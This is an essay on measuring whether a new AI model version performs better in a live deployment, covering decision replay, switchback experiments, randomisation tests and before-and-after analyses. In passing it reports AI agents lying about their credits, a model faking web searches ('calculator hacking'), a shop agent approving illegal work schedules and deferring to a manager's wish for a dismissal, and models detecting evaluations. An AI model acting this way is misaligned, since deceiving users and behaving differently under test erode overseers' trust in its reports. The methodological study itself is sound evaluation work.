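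The finer comparisons have much less support. Three Gemini agents lived in the mixed world, and crimes made up 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6% of their actions. Their rates differed by a factor of 13 even though they shared a model and a town, though not a role. Gemini's overall rate was 4.2% in the mixed world and 5.3% in its own. Akkil and colleagues think better-behaved neighbours modestly restrained the Gemini agents, but one unusually quiet or violent agent could produce a gap of that size. Grok's fall from 4.6% to 0.4% is harder to explain this way, since all three Grok agents in the mixed world stayed below 1.5%.

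Total counts can mislead when runs end at different times. Claude's world had the most verified deception, with 18 cases in which agents claimed to have no credits when the records showed they had some. Grok's world had four, but all its agents died within four days. That is about 1.2 cases per day for Claude and at least one for Grok, so most of the gap in the totals comes from how long the agents survived.

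### How a replay works

A simulated business usually produces one final result per run. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger vending simulation, notes that such results give little insight into why agents succeed or fail. Replay tests individual decisions instead, and it takes far less computation because the model produces one reply rather than running a shop for a simulated year.

Andon Market provides a good example. An employee asked Luna, the agent in charge, for permission to work every day in May to save for a car. Luna agreed, which broke California labour law, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a second-hand account of Andon Labs' research. To find out whether another version would have refused, researchers could proceed as follows:

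1. Copy everything Luna could see when the request arrived, including its instructions, messages, memory files, the staff schedule and its list of tools.
2. Delete Luna's reply and everything that came after it.
3. Give the copy to each model version many times, starting afresh each time.
4. Score the replies by a rule written in advance, such as whether the agent refused or proposed a lawful schedule, without telling the scorer which version wrote them.
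5. Compare the share of acceptable replies from each version.

Every version faces the same employee on the same day with the same inherited state, so season, novelty and stock cannot explain a difference in their answers. The original version should be rerun too, because a single reply from Luna may have been unlucky. The new version's success rate can then be compared with the old version's success rate rather than with its one recorded mistake.

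Large differences take few trials to detect. LobsterBlog reports that in Andon Labs' scenarios with a conflict between staff and business, GLM 5.2 sided with employees 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. Detecting a gap that wide with 80% power takes about 25 independent trials per model. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two versions, with rates near 50%, would take about 1,560 trials per version. Collecting that many replies would still cost less than running a few extra shops.

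But to estimate how well a version handles requests in general, it's better to replay many situations than to replay one many times. Suppose a version makes good decisions half the time on average, and its success rate varies between situations with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If we replay one situation 100 times, the standard error of the estimated average is still about 20 points, because that situation may be unusually easy or hard. If we replay 100 situations once each, the standard error is five points. Replaying one situation many times is useful for estimating how often a version would approve this employee's request.

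### Choosing where to start

The dismissal at Andon Market shows how much depends on which moment researchers save. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising The Decoder's report. Luna's own handbook required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal if they continued. But Luna lost track of the handbook and formally recorded only six of the late arrivals.

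The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. LobsterBlog, citing TIME, adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning and switched to dismissal after a manager made clear that this was the desired outcome.

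The main failure was that Luna did not remember the policy on its own. To test a new version for this, researchers would have to start the replay on one of the mornings when the employee arrived late and see whether the new version looks up the handbook without prompting. A replay that starts after the manager's hint instead mainly measures how readily a version goes along with its boss, and one that starts when Andon Labs asked about the rules measures how a version applies a policy after a reminder to look.

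Even then, the new version would be searching memory files that an older one wrote. The Next Web says Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed says it ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Both could be right if Andon Labs upgraded Luna after the handbook was written but before the dismissal, in which case the version that failed to recall the policy may not have written it.

The dismissal is also hard to score. Under a rule such as "follow the handbook", a warning would be correct at first and dismissal would be correct later, but a fair manager might decide that months without warnings had changed what the employee could expect. Researchers would have to decide which answers are acceptable before running the replay, because otherwise they could choose the rule that favours the version they prefer.

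### Replaying conversations before a release

OpenAI has applied the same idea on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its latest reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the release, the researchers checked the simulation's predictions by applying the same grader to real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

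The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, were right in 7 of the 13.

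Replay did less well on small changes. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor gave a better forecast in nine of the 20 categories, and Williams and colleagues found no overall advantage for replay over this assumption. In the nine categories where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, replay had the smaller error in only three. Replay is therefore more useful for detecting whether an upgrade causes a big shift than for measuring a slight improvement, though the developer can't know before the release which categories will change a lot.

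The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for information. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations it had already handled in real use. The model and conversations were the same, so any remaining gap had to come mainly from the replay setup. That setup accounted for most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold one. Anyone replaying a shop's decisions can run the same check. If the version that made the original decisions behaves very differently in the replay, the replay is probably missing something important from the original situation.

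The study also shows why comparing the weeks before and after an upgrade can mislead. In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed between one model and the next. Not all of that variation is chance, because OpenAI sometimes altered its instructions to a model during that time. But even without a new model, the rate could easily differ as much between two weeks as it did between successive models.

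### When the recorded world cannot answer

A replay is most reliable for the first decision after the saved moment. If the old shopkeeper accepted a supplier's price and the new one asks for a discount, the records don't contain the supplier's answer. Researchers can score the request, but they can't tell whether it would have saved money or driven the supplier away. A replay also misses how the effects of decisions compound, so two versions that look almost equal in it could earn very different amounts over a year.

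Williams and colleagues continued conversations for several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve their predictions. That result is more reassuring for chatbots, where the grader can often recognise misbehaviour in a single reply, than for a business, where it may take weeks of sales to tell whether an order was sensible.

Another solution is to have a second AI model imitate the missing responses. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 records of coding agents working inside OpenAI. A separate model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had little information, the judge wrongly picked the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original record, the code as it stood at the time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to online services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50%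 expected from guessing. Coding work is easier to simulate than running a shop because a company can restore an earlier version of its code but can't recreate how its customers would have behaved.

The saved situation also comes from another version. A new model might never have got into the trouble it has to fix in the replay, so its answer may be weak evidence of how it would do from the start. This seems to matter less for chat than one might expect. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies in its own conversations with its replies in its predecessor's, and calculated that with a perfect replay setup, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. However, their models were closely related and the conversations were usually short, while an agent that has managed a shop for months leaves behind far more notes and habits.

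Rare disasters are also unlikely to appear in a replay. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A shop has far fewer decisions to replay, so researchers would have to look for dangerous situations deliberately, then correct for that selection when estimating how common failures are.

### Simulated customers and real ones

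Simulations avoid the problem of the silent supplier because they generate a response to anything the agent does, but someone has to invent those responses. The simulated customers in the first Vending-Bench reacted to prices and the weather, but they never asked for a discount or claimed that their last can had been warm.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a healthy average profit in the simulation, while the newer Sonnet 3.7 lost money in Anthropic's real shop, partly because staff persuaded it to give products away. The models and tasks differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that success with simulated customers was a poor guide to profit with real ones. Vending-Bench 2 is somewhat closer to real conditions because it includes hostile suppliers.

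Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked a model whether records came from ordinary use or an evaluation. It classified about 5% of real conversations and 5% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of records from each group of conventional tests. A simulated vending business that receives neat emails every morning may be as easy to recognise as those conventional tests. If a new version spots such clues better than the old one, its score could change even though it would run a real shop the same way.

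A simulation that gets the profits wrong can still be useful if it ranks model versions correctly. Andon Labs could check this on the seven real vending machines it had installed in the offices of AI companies and related firms by August 2025. It could run the same versions in the simulation and on the machines, moving each version between offices so that none always had the best location. With three versions, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, so agreement would be weak evidence. The chance of a match falls to one in 24 with four versions and one in 120 with five. The real rankings would also have to be reliable, which again requires several runs of each version.

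## Randomly alternating model versions within one deployment

A company with only one shop can toss a coin each week to decide whether the old or new model version runs it. The weeks then take the place of the customers in an ordinary A/B test. Doctors use the same idea in an *N-of-1 trial* to find out which of two drugs works better for one patient. The patient alternates between the drugs in random order over several periods, ideally without knowing which is which. Such trials suit lasting conditions and drugs that stop working soon after the last dose, because the patient has to return to much the same state before each new period.

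Hiding the model version from staff matters in a shop too, because staff who know that the new version is in charge may help it more or check it more strictly.

### A test based on coin tosses

Suppose a shop divides 12 weeks into six pairs of consecutive weeks and tosses a coin before each pair to decide which version runs first. Pairing gives both versions the same number of weeks and stops a slow seasonal change from favouring either by much. The profits below are invented.

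| Pair | First week | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | $210 | $270 | +$60 |
| 2 | Old | $250 | $290 | +$40 |
| 3 | Old | $180 | $270 | +$90 |
| 4 | New | $240 | $260 | +$20 |
| 5 | New | $260 | $250 | −$10 |
| 6 | Old | $230 | $280 | +$50 |

The new version earned about $42 a week more on average. A *randomisation test* shows how likely the coin tosses alone were to produce such a gain. It assumes that each week's profit would have been the same under either version, so the coin only decided which version it was counted under. If the coin had landed the other way in pair 1, the difference would have been −$60 instead of +$60.

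Six tosses can produce 2⁶ = 64 equally likely orders, and the owner can calculate the average difference for each. Only two orders, the one the coin produced and the same one with pair 5 reversed, give the new version an average gain at least as large as the observed gain. The one-sided *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the new version if the versions are equivalent, is therefore 2/64, or 3.1%.

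If the new version had done better in all six pairs, the p-value would have been 1/64, or about 0.016, the smallest that six pairs can give. With four pairs, the smallest is 1/16, or about 0.063, so even a very large gain could not reach the 5% level. Testing for harm as well as improvement doubles these p-values, so reaching the 5% level then takes at least six pairs.

*Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) develops this kind of test for experiments on a single series of outcomes. The test relies only on the randomness of the coin flips, so profits don't have to follow a normal distribution or be independent from week to week. The p-value is still valid if a shop's bad weeks come in clusters.

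The test can still easily miss a real gain. If the pairs are independent, a version half a standard deviation better would win all six only about 7% of the time. Even if pairing halves the number of weeks needed, detecting the 5% revenue gain from the earlier example would take about 126 pairs, or nearly five years.

### Trading orders and taxi fares

Repeated randomisation works better when a deployment makes many short, separate decisions. Bojinov and Shephard analysed a year of experiments at AHL Partners, a London hedge fund that randomly assigned orders within certain size limits to human traders or computer algorithms. The data covered about 2,270 orders in ten markets for stock-index contracts. They measured *slippage*, which is how much worse the price of the completed order was than the market price.

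One method had an average slippage of 0.55 basis points (hundredths of a percent) and the other 1.60. The randomisation test for all ten markets together gave a p-value of 1%. Only two of the markets showed a significant difference on their own, so combining them helped to detect the overall difference. AHL did not reveal which method was the human one, so readers can't tell whether the human method had the lower slippage.

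This is much better evidence than a trading contest in which each model manages one account for 17 days. A firm could assign orders to an old and a new model version in the same way. Bojinov and Shephard found little sign that the method used for one order affected the results of later ones, but a model that also chose what to hold could affect its successor's results for weeks.

When decisions do affect each other, a company can run a *switchback experiment*, in which it randomly chooses one version for the whole system to use in each period. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that wants to test a new fare algorithm. If the company used the algorithm for only some of the drivers in a city, those drivers' behaviour would change business for all the others, so it switches every driver in the city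 together.

### Carry-over

Even when everyone switches together, one period can affect the next. For example, the old version may order stock that the new one sells a week later. The effect of a version's decisions on results after another version has taken over is called *carry-over*. This is the same problem of inherited state as before, except that in a switchback each version repeatedly inherits from the other.

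Carry-over can hide most of a gain. Suppose the new version adds $60 to profit in each week it runs the shop, and leaves better stock that adds $40 the following week. If it ran the shop permanently, it would add $100 a week. In the paired design, however, the $40 often falls in a week when the old version runs the shop. After the first pair, the new version's stock adds an average of $30 to old-version weeks and only $10 to new-version weeks. The measured gain is therefore $60 + $10 − $30 = $40.

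The randomisation test remains valid despite carry-over, because if the versions are equivalent, there is no difference between them to carry over. If there is a real gain, carry-over distorts its estimated size and makes it harder to detect.

Bojinov and colleagues deal with this by counting a period's result only if the same version also ran for the *m* periods before it, where *m* is the number of further periods a decision can affect. By then, the other version's influence has faded. Few periods qualify if the coin is tossed often, but tossing it rarely leaves few independent comparisons. Under their assumptions, the best compromise is to toss a fair coin once every *m* periods, with the first and last blocks twice as long.

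For a 12-week experiment with two weeks of carry-over, that means tossing the coin before weeks 1, 5, 7 and 9. Four tosses give only 16 possible orders, so the p-value can't fall below 6.3%. The paired design has 64 possible orders over the same 12 weeks, but it would mismeasure the gain.

The experimenter also has to know how long carry-over lasts. In one of Bojinov and colleagues' simulations, the true carry-over was two periods. Assuming one period gave estimates that averaged two-thirds of the true effect, while assuming three gave the right answer on average but raised the variance by half, so it is better to guess slightly too long. They also describe a way to estimate the length from data, but recommend doing this with experiments more than 100 times as long as the carry-over, which is nearly four years for a shop with two weeks of carry-over.

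Ride-hailing companies can do this much faster. The effect of a temporary price rise in a city typically fades within one or two hours, so two weeks contain at least 168 carry-over periods. The shop would need about six and a half years to match that.

### What the remedies cost

In medicine, the patient may take neither drug for a while between periods, which doctors call a *washout*. A shop can't do this because it always needs someone in charge, and the decisions of a human who filled in for a week would also affect later results. The owner can instead let each version run the shop for two weeks and ignore the first week's results. In the example above, this would recover the full $100, but six pairs would take 24 weeks instead of 12.

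Longer periods dilute carry-over without discarding data, because carry-over affects only the first part of each period. They also allow fewer comparisons. With four-week periods, a year fits only six complete pairs of periods.

Resetting the agent's memory prevents one version from picking up the other's false beliefs and bad habits. If the owner starts every period from the same clean file, the agent has to relearn which suppliers deliver late, and the experiment measures how each version performs without experience of the business. If each version instead gets back its own notes from its last turn, those notes will list stock that the other version has since sold. Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents did worse with inaccurate records, so restoring old notes can also hurt performance.

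Customers will remember the old version's discounts after a switch, and they may also learn the schedule. In the paired design, anyone who knows which version ran in the first week of a pair knows which will run in the second, and can wait for it if it is more generous. Choosing each week's version by an independent coin toss makes the next version harder to predict, but may give one version more of the busy weeks.

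A switchback can't evaluate decisions whose effects last as long as the experiment. If the old version signs a three-year lease in the first week, both versions pay the same rent. The comparison may still be fair for daily decisions, but it won't count an expensive lease against the old version. Hiring has the same problem, because a good manager hired by one version also improves results during the other's weeks. So do dismissals, long supply contracts and anything that damages the shop's reputation. Bojinov and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate usually becomes too noisy to be useful when carry-over lasts almost as long as the experiment.

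The owner could have people make such decisions during the trial. A switchback would then show which version is better at ordering snacks and answering customers, but not which version should run a business.

### Upgrading several sites on random dates

In a *multiple-baseline design*, a company with several sites upgrades them one at a time, in random order, and never switches a site back to the old version. The sites not yet upgraded show how the season and other general changes affect sales. If profit rises at each site soon after its own upgrade, but not at the others, a busy month or a new tool introduced everywhere cannot easily explain the pattern.

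The randomisation test also works here, with the possible upgrade orders in place of the coin tosses. Three sites can be upgraded in six orders, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 17%. With four sites there are 24 orders, and the minimum falls to 4.2%. Andon Labs could upgrade its seven office vending machines in 5,040 orders.

Because no site returns to the old version, the new one can run long enough for the results of slow-acting decisions to appear. It still starts from whatever state the old version left, so results from its first weeks may be misleading. The comparison also weakens as more sites change over. If the upgrade takes six months to produce a benefit and the last site changes after three, no site will still be on the old version for comparison.

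Several sites can also run separate switchbacks, each with its own coin tosses, as in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025). Bojinov and Shephard suggest combining the sites' p-values by Fisher's method, which compares −2 times the sum of their logarithms with a standard distribution. Three shops with p-values of 10% each would have a combined p-value of about 3%. This requires the shops' coin tosses to be independent.

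### A marketplace run four times

Organisers can run several copies of some deployments side by side. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace in December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The agents then negotiated on Slack without human intervention, each with a budget of $100.

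Anthropic ran four markets with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants exchanged goods in only one market, an all-Opus one with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They did not know until the end which market was real or that the models differed.

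In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than those represented by Haiku. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus earned $3.64 more per item on average. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. From repeated sales across all four markets, Anthropic estimates that Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Items offered by Opus were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference was not statistically significant.

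Random assignment makes these results far easier to interpret than the profits of Anthropic's shop. The price comparison is less reliable than the count of deals, though, because the agents determined which sales took place. The results also don't show what would happen if everyone upgraded from Haiku to Opus. Sellers gain from higher prices at buyers' expense, so much of the advantage would disappear once both sides had the better model. Opus and Haiku are also models of different sizes rather than successive versions. Successive versions might differ much less, and a market of this size could be too small to detect the difference.

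Participants barely noticed which model had represented them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced, they rated the fairness of deals at an average of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people in the survey who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that split, but so could a moderate preference for Opus. Detecting a true preference rate of 61% with 80% power would take about 170 people. A company that judges upgrades by asking users may therefore miss an improvement that is visible in the prices.

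### When people refuse to work without AI

Randomisation also depends on people accepting whichever option they get. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR researchers asked 16 software developers to list real tasks in projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Listing the tasks first kept developers from choosing or splitting them to suit the tool.

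The 246 tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards still thought it had saved 20%, so their impressions were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider its results unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers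 to decline.

Randomisation can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, so it saves 20% of the time overall. If the developer submits only those 60, even a perfectly randomised trial will find no saving.

After tasks were randomly assigned, some developers were also less likely to finish the ones on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

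METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimates a 4% reduction. The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up does not isolate the improvement in AI tools, because each trial randomised only whether developers could use AI. The tasks, the pay and the developers' habits also changed between the trials. METR thinks it likely that AI helped developers more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

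METR considered several alternatives, including shorter experiments with better pay. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. This would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect.

Another option is to give everyone the same task and randomly assign which model they use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a script for training a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

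Nobody had to work without AI, and unlike the developer trials, the experiment compared two models directly. But METR published it as an unpolished research note, and the result comes from a single task. Fable 5 may be unusually good at speeding up this kind of script. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with different tasks, not just add more participants.

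## Before-and-after analysis of a single deployment

Often nobody plans an experiment before an upgrade, so the company has only one shop's weekly profits from before and after a single upgrade date. An *interrupted time series* is the standard way to analyse such a record. The analyst estimates the trend from the weeks before the upgrade, extends it past the upgrade date, and compares later profits with the extended line, which estimates what the old version would have earned.

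### Telling a step from a trend

For an upgrade in week *T*₀, the usual equation is

profit = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·*D* + *d*·(*t* − *T*₀)·*D* + error

Here *t* is the week number, and *D* is 0 before the upgrade and 1 from the upgrade onwards. *a* is the old version's starting level of profits, *b* is the weekly change in its profits, *c* is the step in profits at the upgrade, and *d* is the change in slope afterwards.

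Consider an invented shop whose owner upgrades the model in week 14. Its weekly profits in dollars are:

- Weeks 1–13, old version: 220, 195, 190, 255, 250, 230, 265, 300, 270, 265, 315, 275, 350
- Weeks 14–26, new version: 315, 361, 357, 328, 354, 400, 406, 377, 443, 419, 405, 431, 487

Average weekly profit rises from $260 under the old version to $391 under the new one. Profits were already rising by $10 a week under the old version, and 13 weeks of that growth account for $130 of the $131 difference. An analyst who ignored the trend would report a gain of $131 a week, about seven standard errors from zero.

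Fitting the equation gives *b* = $10, *c* = −$5 and *d* = $1. The line fitted to the later weeks starts $5 below the extended line in week 14 and then rises slightly faster. If the weeks are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the step runs from −$44 to +$34, so there is no sign that the upgrade did anything, though it could still have produced a useful gain. The analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting a true step of about $53.

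The interval is wide because the analysis estimates a trend as well as the step. This makes the variance of the estimated step about four times that of a simple difference between averages, so it takes about four times as many weeks of data to reach the same precision.

The term (*t* − *T*₀) is easy to get wrong. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) printed the equation with *t* in its place, which Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2020) corrected. The fitted lines are the same either way, but with *t* alone, *c* measures the gap between them at week 0 instead of at the upgrade. For the invented shop, *c* would be −$19 instead of −$5.

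The tutorial's example shows the method under good conditions. Italy banned smoking in public places on 10 January 2005, and the analysis covers 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events. After adjustment for the seasons and for extra variation between months, admissions fell by about 11% (95% interval 5% to 16%). The ban had a clear starting date, its effect on the heart should appear quickly, and each month had between 600 and 1,100 admissions. A shop that changes its model also has a clear date, but it usually can't expect such a quick effect or such large monthly counts.

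In a shop, the effect of better purchasing may not appear until the old stock has sold. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise deciding in advance whether to expect a step, a change in slope or a delayed effect. An analyst who tries five delays and reports the best one is more likely to report a false alarm. If the five tests were independent, the chance would be 23% instead of 5%.

Using a straight line also assumes that the earlier trend would have continued at the same rate. New shops often grow quickly and then level off. A line fitted to the early growth would predict profits that the shop was never going to reach, and an analyst would wrongly blame the upgrade for the shortfall. A café that opens to curious crowds could lead to the opposite error, because a line fitted to the early decline would predict far too few customers later, and the analyst would credit the upgrade with the difference.

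The analyst can rely less on the line by using only the weeks close to the upgrade, which economists call a *regression discontinuity in time*. Fewer other things can change in a short window, but there is also less data. With four weeks on each side, the standard error of the step in the invented shop rises from $19 to about $36. Inherited state also matters most in the first four weeks after the upgrade.

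### Weeks that resemble their neighbours

A shop that has a good week often has another one straight afterwards, because the same regular customers are in town or the same popular drink is in stock. This resemblance is called *autocorrelation*, and it means that each new week adds less information than an independent one would. If neighbouring weeks have a correlation of ρ, weeks two apart have a correlation of ρ², and so on, then the average of *n* weeks is only as precise as the average of this many independent weeks:

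effective observations ≈ *n*(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

If the correlation between consecutive weeks is ρ = 0.6, 26 weeks of data estimate the average only as precisely as 26 × 0.4 ÷ 1.6 = 6.5 independent weeks would. The standard error of the average is therefore twice what the analyst would calculate by treating the weeks as independent.

Correlated errors affect the estimated step less than the average, because the step depends mostly on the weeks next to the upgrade, and errors that those weeks share partly cancel. If the invented shop's errors had a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the step would rise by about 40%, from $19 to $27. The smallest step with an 80% chance of detection would then be about $75 a week.

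Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that seasonal patterns cause much of the autocorrelation in health data, so adjusting for the season often removes it. A shop with half a year of records can't estimate its seasonal pattern or measure ρ well. An estimate of 0.6 from 26 weeks is compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.9. Over that range, the effective sample size falls from 14 weeks to fewer than two.

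The same problem arises when an analyst has many records from a few periods. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, a voice-and-video agent that interviews job candidates for the recruitment company micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. Zhang and Esposito combined the scores for nine aspects of each interview, such as delays and interruptions, into an index. After micro1 released a new version on 12 April, the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations. The p-value is 0.008 if the interviews are treated as independent, but anything unusual about one fortnight affects every interview in it. Treating the four batches around the release as the units gives a p-value of 0.29.

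### Changes that arrive together

More data cannot separate the effects of two changes that begin in the same week. If the shop gets a new inventory tool along with the new model, the analyst can add a second variable that is 0 before the tool arrives and 1 afterwards, but it will have the same value as *D* in every week. If profits step up by $60, the equation fits equally well whether the model added $60 and the tool nothing, the tool added $60 and the model nothing, or the model added $100 and the tool reduced profits by $40. Ten more years of records would make the estimate of the $60 more precise, but the analyst still could not tell how much of it came from the model.

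If the two changes happen at different times, their effects can be separated, but only imprecisely when the gap is short. If the tool arrives two weeks after the model, only those two weeks provide data on the new model without the tool. Even with no trend to estimate, the standard error of the model's effect in the invented shop would be about $18, compared with $9 if the tool had never arrived. If the tool arrived four weeks after the model, the standard error would be about $14. Project Vend changed instructions, tools, staff and locations as well as models, so its owners would have had to space out many changes to separate their effects.

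Zara's April release combined a new speech model, a rewritten component for producing the agent's voice and a large rewrite of its instructions. The index rose, but so did the share of interviews with a critical failure, by 4.7 percentage points. One change may have caused the improvement and another the rise in failures, but we cannot tell from the scores which did what. Zhang and Esposito also found a fault that overwrote some recordings when candidates reconnected, so part of the apparent rise in failures may come from the recordings rather than the agent.

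A change in how a company measures performance can shift scores as much as a change in the agent. A second reviewer joined in late May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. As this reviewer took on about half the work, the raw scores showed almost no trend (0.002 standard deviations a month). After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.10 standard deviations a month. They could make the adjustment because the first reviewer had scored part of every batch. If the company had replaced one reviewer with the other on the day of an upgrade, the new reviewer's lower scores would have made the model look worse.

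Some changes do not appear in the company's records. Zhang and Esposito searched for the largest jump in Zara's index and found one of 0.34 standard deviations in late May, seven weeks after the last release. The release may have taken time to show its full effect, someone may have changed a setting outside the code records, the supplier may have updated the model under the same name, or the mix of candidates may have changed.

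Companies that rent a model over the internet are exposed to these silent updates. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found abrupt, lasting shifts in models' answers on three dates. One matched a known update to GPT-4o, but the researchers found no clear causes for the others. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), Mistral's average score for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50 when the provider moved the researchers' account to a new interface. The new interface does not show which model it uses, so the fall could be due to a new model, new instructions or both. A company that compares the weeks before and after a planned upgrade may therefore be comparing more than two versions.

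A fault that affects everyone is easier to correct for. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a quality problem from 16 to 20 April 2026, starting on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Users who upgraded that day may have got worse results, but so may users who stayed with Opus 4.6. Comparing the two groups removes the part of the fault's effect that they shared, which is impossible with data on the upgraded users alone.

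### Comparison series

*Difference-in-differences* uses such a comparison. A company that upgrades one of its shops calculates

effect = change at the upgraded shop − change at the other shops

If weekly profits rise from $300 to $420 at the upgraded shop and from $250 to $340 on average at the others, the estimated effect of the upgrade is $120 − $90 = $30 a week. The calculation removes the effect of anything that raises profits equally at all the shops, such as a warm spring. It assumes that without the upgrade, the upgraded shop's profit would have risen by the same amount as the others'.

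"The same amount" could mean the same number of dollars or the same percentage. The other shops grew by $90, or 36%. If the upgraded shop would also have grown by 36% without the upgrade, it would have reached $408, and the estimated effect falls from $30 to $12. The owner should choose between dollars and percentages before the upgrade, preferably by checking whether the shops grew by similar dollar amounts or similar percentages in earlier months.

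*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used both a discontinuity in time and difference-in-differences. After the platform began testing an AI writing tool, the trend in petition outcomes seemed to improve both in countries with the tool and in countries without it. An analyst with data only from the countries with the tool could have credited the tool for the improvement.

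Sometimes no single shop resembles the upgraded one, but a weighted blend of several does. A *synthetic control* is such a blend, made from shops that did not upgrade. The analyst chooses the weights so that the blend follows the upgraded shop as closely as possible before the upgrade, then compares the two afterwards. For example, the best blend might be 50% shop A, 30% shop B and 20% shop C. If those shops later earn $500, $400 and $350 a week, the blend earns $440. If the upgraded shop earns $480, the estimated gain is $40 a week. With few shops and many possible weights, a close fit before the upgrade can be accidental, so the fit needs to hold over a long period.

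*Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen et al., 2015) describes a method that can use the upgraded site's own history and comparison series to forecast what would have happened without the upgrade. The estimated effect is the gap between the actual results and the forecast, which comes with a range of uncertainty. The comparison series can come from sources other than AI-run shops. The number of people who enter the building each day might work well, provided that the shop is too small to influence it.

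All three methods fail if the upgrade affects the comparison series. For example, if the new version takes customers from the company's other shops, those shops' profits fall and the upgrade looks better than it is.

### What one upgraded site can prove

To judge whether a gap is unusually large, the analyst can run a *placebo test*. For each of the other sites, the analyst treats it as the upgraded one, builds a blend from the remaining sites and calculates the gap. *Synthetic Regressing Control* (2023) gives the p-value as the upgraded site's rank divided by the total number of sites. With one upgraded shop and three others, the best possible rank is 1 of 4, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/4.

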